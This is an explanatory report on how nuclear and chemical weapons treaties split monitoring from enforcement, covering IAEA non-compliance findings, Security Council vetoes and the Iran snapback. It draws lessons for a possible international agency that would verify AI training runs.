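# Separating monitoring from enforcement in international agreements, and what it would mean for an AI agency

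## The steps between a broken commitment and a penalty

States that sign a treaty restricting a dangerous technology must decide who checks compliance and what happens to a state that breaks it. For nuclear and chemical weapons, they gave these two jobs to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical ones. Both report what they find, but neither can order a trade embargo or the use of force. The United Nations Security Council can order either, and governments can impose some penalties on their own.

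The arrangement matters for AI because people who want an international AI agreement often take the nuclear agency as their model. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among them. An AI agency built on that model would be a monitor-only body that inspects, assesses and publishes, and leaves punishment to others.

Monitoring here means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, including by inspection. Enforcement means penalizing a party for breaking one. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) instead treats compliance and enforcement as a continuum. When a state lets international officials into its prisons because a treaty requires it, the state is complying, but the officials could equally be described as enforcing the treaty. The paper also counts public naming and shaming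 as a fairly hard form of enforcement, which would make a critical inspection report a penalty in itself. Under the narrower definition used here, publication is part of monitoring, because any harm to the party depends on how others react.

The process can be divided into five steps: gathering evidence, assessing it, formally finding a breach, deciding on a response, and carrying it out.

### An undeclared training run

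Suppose thirty states agree to declare any AI training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations in advance and open it to inspectors. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and the number of operations is a rough guide to how capable the model may turn out. The agreement creates an agency with a professional staff, called the secretariat, and a board on which some member states sit and vote. A company in Northland, one of the member states, carries out such a run, and Northland does not declare it.

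The evidence would probably be fragmentary at first. Suppose a chip maker's sales records show 100,000 advanced chips going to a site in Northland, and another government hands over satellite pictures of new cooling equipment there. The secretariat then asks for a visit, and its inspectors copy electricity records that show the site at full load for 150 days. The inspectors need a legal right of entry, or at least Northland's consent, but much of the other evidence can come from governments, journalists or the company's employees.

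The secretariat's analysts would then have to judge from this partial evidence whether Northland exceeded the limit. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the site performs 10^20 a second, and 150 days at that rate comes to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, roughly 30% over the limit. If the chips managed only 70% of that rate, the total falls to about 0.9 × 10^27, and Northland had nothing to declare. The company may also reply that half the chips spent those months serving customers rather than training. After weighing all this, the analysts might well conclude that an undeclared run was likely but not certain.

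A finding of non-compliance is a formal decision that Northland broke its obligations. It requires judging whether "likely" is good enough and whether the missing declaration was an oversight or a deception. In this example the board votes on the finding, and governments on the board may have reasons for their votes that have nothing to do with chips.

Choosing a response is another separate decision. The board might suspend Northland's share in any benefits the agreement offers, or pass the finding to the Security Council, which is called a referral. A state that makes the chips might also stop selling them to Northland without waiting for anyone else. Customs officers, banks and exporters in many countries then have to act on whatever is decided, and an embargo won't hurt Northland much if one large supplier ignores it.

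So "monitoring versus enforcement" is a simplification. A secretariat may do the first two steps, voting member states the third, and another body or individual states the last two, and a case can stall at each handover. The phrase also leaves out a choice about the third step. Two agencies with no power to punish can differ a good deal if one publishes its staff's conclusions directly and the other waits for governments to vote.

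### The IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and had 178 member states in 2024. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its best-known task comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those states to accept IAEA safeguards (VCDNP, 2022).

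Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out the route from a breach to the Security Council. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance it finds and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Statute uses "shall" at every stage, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as automatic in theory. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains that in practice the Board need not make a formal finding if it judges that the circumstances do not warrant one. Once the Board makes a finding, it must report it to the Council, but the Statute sets no deadline.

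The Board consists of 35 states. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. A simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, and no state has a veto. The staff may not take instructions from any government, which makes the secretariat independent of each one individually. But the Statute places the Director General under the Board's authority and control, so governments can still control the secretariat collectively.

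The IAEA has three penalties available, so Wasil is only nearly right that it does not punish states. The Board can suspend the technical assistance a state receives and call for the return of nuclear materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The first two can only hurt a state that was receiving assistance, materials or equipment through the agency.

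The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and had 193 parties in 2024. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they hold. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), governments declare their weapons and relevant industrial sites, and inspectors from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat check the declarations through routine visits. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though no state had done so by the time of Revill, Borrie and colleagues' 2019 review, *Compliance and Enforcement*.

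Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an Executive Council of 41 states considers cases of non-compliance, and a Conference of all the parties has authority over the Council. The text is vague about who decides that a state has broken the Convention. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and later worked in the Secretariat, recalls in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power, and describes the decision as a political process that is supposed to rest on the Secretariat's facts.

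Those voting rules make it hard to stop an inspection and fairly hard to condemn a state. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to block it. Most other decisions of substance need two thirds of all the Council's members, 28 votes out of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA does not count abstentions. When its Board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, 23 states voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against and eight abstained (The Express Tribune, 2026). Under the OPCW's rule, a 35-member board would have needed 24 votes in favour, so the same tally would have failed by one vote.

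The OPCW's penalties resemble the IAEA's. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference can restrict or suspend a state's rights and privileges, recommend collective measures to the other parties, and bring grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Article VIII bars the OPCW from expelling a member, although Wasil's article says it can.

### The Security Council and the veto

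The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice, any permanent member can block the decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining, as the United Nations' *Voting System* sets out. This power, called the veto, does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to discuss a subject.

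Referral to the Security Council matters because Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter gives the Council powers that the IAEA's Board lacks. If the Council determines that a situation threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions, from trade restrictions to the cutting of transport links, and it can authorize force if it considers sanctions inadequate. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. But the Council must make that determination itself, and a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA or the OPCW does not oblige it to act.

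A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but it may vote on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. This matters a great deal for AI because if Northland were China or the United States, it could veto the penalties against itself.

National governments carry out the fifth step, even when the Council is united. Wasil and colleagues point out that each state has to put UN sanctions into effect at home. The UN also has no armed forces at its disposal, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, so the Council authorises others to use force.

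When the Council is blocked, other states can still take countermeasures. International law permits a state to answer another's breach by withholding something it would otherwise owe. Dunworth gives the example of a dispute over air services. The United States believed France had broken an agreement and stopped French planes from landing, and a tribunal held in 1978 that the United States had done no wrong. It is less clear whether countermeasures are lawful under an arms control treaty, because the law exempts certain humanitarian obligations from them and a ban on using a weapon may count as one. Dunworth adds that countermeasures are politically difficult without independent or credible confirmation of a breach. A monitor with no power to punish may therefore still have a role in enforcement, because its finding can give a government the justification it needs.

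### What an AI monitor could observe

IAEA analysts compare a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and with trade data, news reports and information from other governments. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considered whether each of 24 of the agency's verification tools could have an AI counterpart. Three of these tools cover most of what an AI agency might hope to see.

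A database of public information is the easiest monitoring method to set up. It would include shipping records for computing hardware, patents, company announcements and research papers. Independent researchers could build it now because they don't need anyone's consent. Model tests are harder to set up. Companies already publish some results when they release a model, and Krawec suggests that they could also report incidents, outside audits and the findings of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such reports cover only what a company is willing to disclose.

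The closest thing to nuclear accounting would be a confidential inventory of the chips and other hardware in each large data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low at present, because it needs a central body that can compel AI developers to report, and none exists. No international body has the right to send inspectors into data centres either.

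Even a complete inventory would not settle the Northland case. The company could truthfully list all 100,000 chips at the site and still hide what they had computed. To find that out, an agency would need inspectors inside the building, or technical aids that Krawec mentions from earlier research, such as tamper-proof chips and cryptographic signatures that authenticate data.

An agency can be useful without discovering every breach itself. Revill and colleagues note that parties other than the IAEA, often governments with satellites and intelligence services, detected the significant past violations of its safeguards agreements. But when a government accuses a rival on secret evidence, the rival can dismiss the charge as political. If a secretariat can check the accusation and people trust it, its findings are harder to dismiss.

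The histories of existing monitors bear on whether an AI agency's findings would be more believable if it did not also impose penalties, and whether those findings would then have no effect. The second question depends partly on why states keep treaties, and Dunworth describes two rival schools of thought. If states comply only when it directly serves their interests, sanctions are essential and publishing a finding without them will change little. If states also care about their reputation and about the system working, publication alone can encourage some compliance.

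## The IAEA's referrals to the Security Council, from Iraq to Iran

By late 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors had made seven findings of non-compliance against six states and reported all seven to the Security Council. No other arms control body has reported so many cases to the Council. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) traced the first six and concluded that none had followed the direct process set out in the IAEA Statute.

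In practice, many more people handle a case than the Statute mentions, and most cases never reach the Board. Analysts who work with satellite images and foreign intelligence now share the inspectors' job. The head of the safeguards department decides which problems deserve the Director General's attention, and the Director General usually tries to settle them privately before going to the Board.

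Sometimes the threat of a report is enough to make a state back down. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at an Egyptian research centre in 2007 and 2008, Egypt's ambassador sent a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill intent. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian who was Director General from 1997 to 2009, replied that he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's failings unless the ambassador withdrew the letter. Egypt sent a conciliatory answer within days.

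### Who calls it non-compliance

Article XII.C of the Statute has inspectors determine whether a state complies, but the Board is to act on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". Governments have kept that decision for themselves because, Findlay explains, they are reluctant to accept international jurisdiction over their security, and each knows it could someday be the accused. This also helps the secretariat, which can present evidence without having to pronounce a member state guilty.

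The secretariat used to declare states non-compliant itself. Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, told the Board that Iraq, Romania and North Korea were in non-compliance. That changed in 2003, when the United States wanted a finding that would send Iran to the Security Council. ElBaradei's lawyers told him he did not have to use the word "non-compliance", so he wrote of "breaches" instead, and in the following twelve years the secretariat's reports never described a state as non-compliant. ElBaradei said he did not want to prejudice the Board, but Australia's delegation objected that avoiding the word was itself a political choice. Findlay sides with ElBaradei because he thinks the governments on the Board should take responsibility for the accusation.

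This defence would be more convincing if ElBaradei had then left the decision to the Board. Peter Jenkins, who represented the United Kingdom on the Board, recalled that ElBaradei openly tried to prevent the 2005 vote against Iran. ElBaradei had failed to prevent the 2003 invasion of Iraq and feared a repeat. He could not punish Iran himself, but he cared a great deal about what others might do with his reports, and that could well have affected how he worded them.

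### How much discretion the Board has

Lawyers disagree about whether the Board may choose not to report a case to the Security Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that the word "shall" in the Statute requires the Board to report. But most safeguards agreements follow a 1972 model with softer wording. Under its paragraph 19, the Board "may" report a state if the IAEA cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

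Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reconciles the two texts by drawing on the negotiations over the model agreement. The drafters doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion, so they wanted the Board to be able to act on strong suspicion. On this reading, "may" lets the Board report a case before diversion is proven, but the Board must still report it once there is proof.

The Board still has plenty of freedom, because member states have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. Carlson, who used to run Australia's nuclear safeguards office, would reserve the term for a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose. He thinks the Board should ask whether diversion is more likely than not. A state that failed to declare nuclear material would have to show that the failure had an innocent explanation, and a state that refused to cooperate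 could be non-compliant for that reason alone.

The IAEA did not find South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance. In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier, and inspectors then learned of older experiments with plutonium. Egypt had failed to declare materials and activities, some of them decades old. Carlson points to poor training and weak regulators in both countries, which would explain the failures without any plan to build a bomb. According to Findlay, Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, called the decision on South Korea "an unfortunate precedent" and noted that the country had refused inspectors' requests to visit its laser research centre in 2002 and 2003.

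South Korea's treatment is hard to reconcile with Romania's. In 1992 the Board reported Romania to the Security Council, for information only, because its previous government had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. South Korea's experiments were hardly more trivial. But Romania's new leaders had volunteered for the inspection, and ElBaradei thought they did so to discredit the dictator they had replaced. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against a referral, and American officials also did not want an ally treated like Iran. A stricter definition of non-compliance would make such favouritism easier to spot, and Carlson wants the IAEA and its members to work out a common understanding of the term. Findlay doubts that any definition would settle the ambiguous cases, which are the ones that cause the arguments.

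### Seven findings and how long they took

The table counts from the month when the IAEA, the Security Council or the public first had specific evidence of the breach. For the second Iranian case, it counts from 2019, when Iran's failures began, according to the Board's resolution as quoted by the Saudi Gazette.

| State | First evidence | Finding | Wait | Security Council action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
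| Iraq | April 1991 | July 1991 | 3 months | Ordered disarmament in April 1991, before the finding | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania | April 1992 | June 1992 | 2 months | None | New government had already corrected the breach |
| North Korea | June 1992 | April 1993 | 10 months | Resolution without sanctions in May 1993; sanctions in October 2006 | Tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 |
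| Libya | December 2003 | March 2004 | 3 months | Statement welcoming Libya's cooperation in April 2004 | Gave up its programme; Board closed the case in 2008 |
| Iran | August 2002 | September 2005 | 37 months | Statement in March 2006; sanctions from December 2006 | Kept enriching uranium; nuclear deal in July 2015 |
| Syria | April 2008 | June 2011 | 38 months | None | Refused further access; unresolved in 2015 |
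| Iran | 2019 | June 2025 | About 6 years | Board did not report the finding until September 2026 | Unresolved |

The three quickest findings were against a state that had just lost a war and two that had confessed. North Korea disputed the accusation, and its case took ten months even though laboratory analysis of its plutonium contradicted its declaration. Findlay counts it as the only major case up to 2015 that the secretariat detected by itself. Since the North Korean case, every finding against a state that disputed the evidence has taken more than three years.

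The Board can also wait before reporting a finding of non-compliance. It reported North Korea within five days, but took 133 days to report its first finding on Iran and 454 days to report its second, and needed a separate resolution each time. This delay explains why Carlson dates the first Iran finding to 2006, the year of the report, although the Board made it in September 2005.

Support on the Board fell from 31 votes against Iraq to 28 against North Korea, 22 against Iran and 17 against Syria. Findlay reads the decline as strong evidence that the Board was becoming more politicized. But 27 states voted to report Iran in February 2006, five months after the vote of 22, and 23 voted to report it again in 2026. The accused state's recent behaviour may affect the vote about as much as any long-term trend.

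The Board rarely uses its own penalties. On 10 June 1994 it suspended all non-medical technical assistance to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. According to Findlay, the Board usually prefers to report a state to the Security Council because it fears this kind of retaliation.

### Iran from 2002 to 2014

Iran's case began on 14 August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had been giving the IAEA information about Iran since the early 1990s, but the group's claims were specific and public enough for the agency to act on. Iran agreed to a visit in October and then postponed it until February 2003.

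During that visit Iran admitted that Natanz was a plant for enriching uranium, a process that can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium without declaring it. Iran replied that under its agreement it did not have to declare Natanz until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The IAEA had asked all states to accept an earlier deadline, and Iran had so far declined.

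In his first written report, in June 2003, ElBaradei listed Iran's "failures" to declare material and facilities. In his third, on 10 November, he concluded that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work and breached its safeguards agreement, but added that there was no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme. The American representative responded that the agency was dismissing facts its own investigation had uncovered. Findlay considers the statement about evidence technically true but unnecessary, and tone-deaf to the Board's mood.

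The Board now had what it needed for a finding, but it did not vote until September 2005, when it relied on the breaches described in this November 2003 report. Diplomacy took up most of the 22 months in between. Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and to act as if an Additional Protocol were in force. Such a protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement. The deal with Iran broke down in mid-2004. That November, Iran agreed to a second suspension on condition that the three European countries would not support a referral.

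So the Europeans were using the threat of the Security Council as leverage, and they would lose it if the Board made a finding of noncompliance. The Board was also divided. The United States wanted a referral from the start, while many non-aligned states backed Iran and at one point called for the case to be closed. Because of the Iraq war, several governments were wary of anything that might justify another war.

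The second deal collapsed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidency in June 2005 and his government resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. The Europeans then proposed reporting Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China objected that the IAEA could resolve the matter itself, so the Europeans removed the referral from their draft resolution but kept the finding. The resolution passed on 24 September by 22 votes to one (Venezuela), with 12 abstentions.

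In November the Board again put off reporting Iran, this time because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran through a joint venture in Russia. Iran turned the offer down and in January 2006 began removing IAEA seals from its enrichment equipment. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour.

The Security Council issued a statement in March 2006 and demanded in July that Iran stop enriching within a month. In December it imposed sanctions, which it widened in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The first sanctions came 52 months after the press conference. Gathering the evidence for the November 2003 report took about 15 of those months. Another 22 passed before the finding and four more before the referral, and the Council deliberated for the remaining 11.

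Russia and China could have vetoed each of these resolutions. Iran had probably made that harder by rejecting Russia's offer and breaking the seals so soon after the two countries had argued for more time. The sanctions were also fairly easy for them to accept, because the first round targeted nuclear and missile supplies rather than the wider economy and let Russia finish the power reactor it was building for Iran at Bushehr. The possibility of a veto may therefore have weakened the sanctions.

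Iran responded to the referral by announcing at once that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors broader access. It stayed in the IAEA and continued to accept ordinary inspections. According to Findlay, only Japan received more inspections in the years that followed. The agency could verify that Iran was not diverting the material it had declared, but it repeatedly reported that it could not rule out undeclared material elsewhere. In November 2011 the agency published a 14-page annex on possible weapons work, including work on detonators and on fitting a nuclear device to a missile, and described the information behind it as "overall, credible".

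Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. Negotiations that led to a comprehensive deal began in 2013, and Wasil credits the sanctions with bringing them about. The sanctions probably helped, but by then the United States and the European Union had added much harsher measures against Iran's oil exports and banks, so it's hard to say how much the Security Council's sanctions achieved. The threat of referral, by contrast, had twice got Iran to suspend enrichment, though only for some months.

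### Syria's undeclared reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, before the IAEA had inspected it. The following April, the United States gave the agency intelligence indicating that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. American officials had reached that conclusion before the attack but had not told the agency, and ElBaradei complained that they had made it look foolish.

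Inspectors reached the site in June 2008. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, and it would not show them the debris. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs. Syria maintained that the destroyed building had been a missile plant but produced no documents to support this, and it did not let the inspectors return. Israel also refused to share its evidence.

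The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection in Syria, which allows access beyond routine visits. Several Western governments wanted one, as did Olli Heinonen, then head of safeguards. ElBaradei saw no clear legal basis for it. Findlay finds that odd given the evidence of undeclared activity, but he also reports that few members of the Board were eager to pursue Syria at all. Some Western governments hoped to draw Syria away from Iran.

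Working without Syria's help, ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. The secretariat based this on the similarity of the building's layout to that of a North Korean reactor, its water supply, the uranium particles, and signs that Syria had tried to disguise it. Some former officials said it was new for the Board to act on a best assessment rather than proof. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, thought the case would have been stronger if Syria had first refused a special inspection.

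The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The argument has some merit, because the Security Council's power to impose sanctions depends on such a threat. But accepting it would let a state escape the Council by demolishing the evidence, and it left out Syria's continuing refusal to answer questions. The Council took no action.

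### Referral without a protector

Wasil concludes from Iran and Syria that enforcement depends heavily on what the great powers want. The seven findings only partly support the stronger claim that referral works as long as no permanent member protects the accused.

These referrals suggest that a protector can stop the Security Council from acting. China voted against the finding on North Korea in 1993, and its opposition led the Council to request compliance rather than demand it. The Council imposed no sanctions for another 13 years, until North Korea tested a bomb. Russia and China both supported Syria, and the Council took no action against it. Iran faced sanctions within a year of losing the two countries' support on the IAEA Board.

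There is much less evidence that referral succeeds when nobody objects. The Security Council was already disarming Iraq when the IAEA reported Iraq's breach. Romania and Libya had admitted their breaches before the Board voted, and the Board reported them for information only. Only Iran's referral, in 2006, led fairly directly to sanctions, and Iran was still enriching uranium when it agreed to the nuclear deal nine years later.

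Other states' willingness to protect a state can also change over time. China let sanctions on North Korea pass in 2006. Russia and China helped to refer Iran that year, but voted against referring it in September 2026, during a war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* that inspectors by then had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites. A state deciding whether to cheat would have to guess which states will protect it when the Board votes several years later.

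All six states in the table lacked a veto, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-armed are the permanent members of the Security Council. The IAEA has therefore never had to decide whether to report one of those five. An AI agency might have to make that decision if a company in the United States or China hid a training run.

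## The Iran snapback and other penalties designed to survive a veto

Russia and China could block Security Council sanctions on Syria, but in 2015 they agreed to a rule that took this power away from them in the case of Iran. The rule was part of a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached that July with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran would cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two thirds and give up 98% of its enriched uranium. In return, the Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006.

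Western governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, without having to win over Russia and China again. The snapback gave them one by making lifted sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted.

### How the snapback works

The Council adopted the rule unanimously on 20 July 2015 as part of resolution 2231. The text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), lays down this procedure:

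1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council adopts the draft, the sanctions stay off. They also stay off if the notifying state tells the Council within the 30 days that the problem is solved.
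4. Otherwise the six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Imposing sanctions normally takes nine Security Council votes and no veto from a permanent member, but under the snapback, a resolution to keep sanctions lifted must meet the same conditions. France, for example, could notify the Council and then veto the draft resolution, and the sanctions would return even if the other 14 members wanted them to stay off. A Russian veto would not help Iran, because voting down the draft brings the sanctions back. Germany has no veto, but it could start the process and rely on an ally's veto, or on seven of the 15 members declining to support the draft.

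Snapback does not require an IAEA finding. The Director General reports problems to the Board of Governors and the Security Council in parallel, but a government has to decide that a breach is significant and take responsibility for the accusation.

Russia and China accepted only a narrow limit on their veto. The snapback could only restore sanctions that both had already voted for, and it would expire after ten years. The resolution also bars anyone from treating the deal as a precedent for other states. The penalty applied only to Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could in principle have notified the Council of an American breach, but doing so would have brought back the sanctions on Iran itself.

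Using the snapback also put inspections at risk. The resolution records Iran's warning that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, which included wider inspections than Iran had otherwise accepted. That gave the other parties a reason to save the snapback for a serious breach. France told the Council in 2025 that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, yet the European parties waited six years to notify the Council.

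### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The United States argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that resolution 2231 names it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not cancel a right the resolution had given it. Most Council members thought that a country that has left a deal is no longer a participant in it, a view The Soufan Center (2025) shares. The Council never voted, and the UN continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

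The resolution does not specify who decides whether a notification is valid. The snapback is automatic only once the Council's president and the UN's staff accept one as valid.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were still in the deal when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. The snapback was due to expire on 18 October, so they had about three weeks left to start the 30-day clock. They offered to extend resolution 2231, and so postpone the decision, if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

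On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, which also failed by four votes to nine. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

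Before then, the threat had helped persuade Iran to sign an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. It covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. The think tank CFR attributes Iran's willingness to negotiate a new plan partly to fear of the snapback and partly to fear of further attacks. *Snapback sends West back to drawing board on Iran's nuclear programme* (Hafezi, Irish and Murphy, 2025) reports that the E3 had hoped inspectors would quickly return to the bombed sites. No inspector had yet entered one, and France's ambassador complained on 26 September that Iran would not even reveal where it kept some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

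Russia's ambassador told the Council the same day that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Russia argued that the E3 had themselves violated the deal. Another objection, in a document circulated by the United Nations (2025), was that the parties had to use the deal's own dispute procedure first. The British ambassador answered that the resolution required only a notification.

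The text of resolution 2231 supports the British reading fairly well. It only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedure, and it does not require a notifying state to have a clean record. Russia and China also maintain that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ending all the sanctions. But the resolution cancels that expiry if the sanctions have already returned, so this argument works only if the snapback was invalid.

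The UN's staff had to side with either the E3, by treating the sanctions as restored, or Russia, by doing nothing. They treated the sanctions as restored. According to NIAC's *Iran's Snapback Sanctions*, Iran's ambassador then accused the UN Secretariat of breaching Article 100 of the UN Charter, which requires it to be independent of governments.

### Sanctions without a panel to watch them

According to RUSI's *Snapback*, the restored measures include an arms embargo, bans on supplying nuclear and missile technology, and some financial restrictions. The European Union and the United Kingdom put them into effect and added sanctions of their own, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025). The Council of the EU (2025) announced that ten other European countries, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, had promised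 to align their policies with the EU's decision.

American officials allege that Russia has violated the restored resolutions by repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 (reported by VOA). If the allegations are true, the arms embargo is not restraining one of the most important suppliers. But they come from a government at war with Iran, and the independent experts who should be checking them are not in place.

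Those experts should have come back with the sanctions. The earlier resolutions had set up a Security Council committee, known as the 1737 Committee, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Council members must approve the panel's appointments by consensus. The UN Secretary-General proposed names, but China and Russia apparently rejected the candidates in April 2026, and they also opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee still had no chair in September.

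Two Council votes in 2026 show where the veto still works. On 12 March, eleven members voted to discuss the committee's work, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The discussion went ahead because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. On 17 September, members voted the same way on a resolution to renew the panel's mandate for a year, but this time the votes of China and Russia counted as vetoes and the resolution failed. The drafters in 2015 had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but the panel's mandate still needed regular renewal by an ordinary resolution.

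The sanctions remain in force, at least for the states that recognize them. The American deputy ambassador said the UN experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A monitoring team from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could replace them without Russian or Chinese approval, but all four countries are Iran's accusers, so Iran could easily dismiss the team's reports.

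A permanent member that cannot stop a penalty can still hold up the Council's other work in response, as happened in the dispute over Iran. In December 2025 Colombia gave up its claim to chair the committee on Haiti so that the Council could agree on the chairs of all its sanctions committees, but the Iran dispute then blocked the agreement, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

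### The finding of June 2025 and the wars that followed

Before the snapback, on 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. That same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States soon joined the attacks, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

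In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites since and have lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons need. By the IAEA's standard, that is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriches it further. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site.

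The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route out of the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire began on 7 April, but the two sides had not reached a settlement by September, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

The agency's report of 13 November 2026 contained little new evidence because inspectors had visited only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr in the previous quarter. They did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. The agency's guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched uranium, but it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

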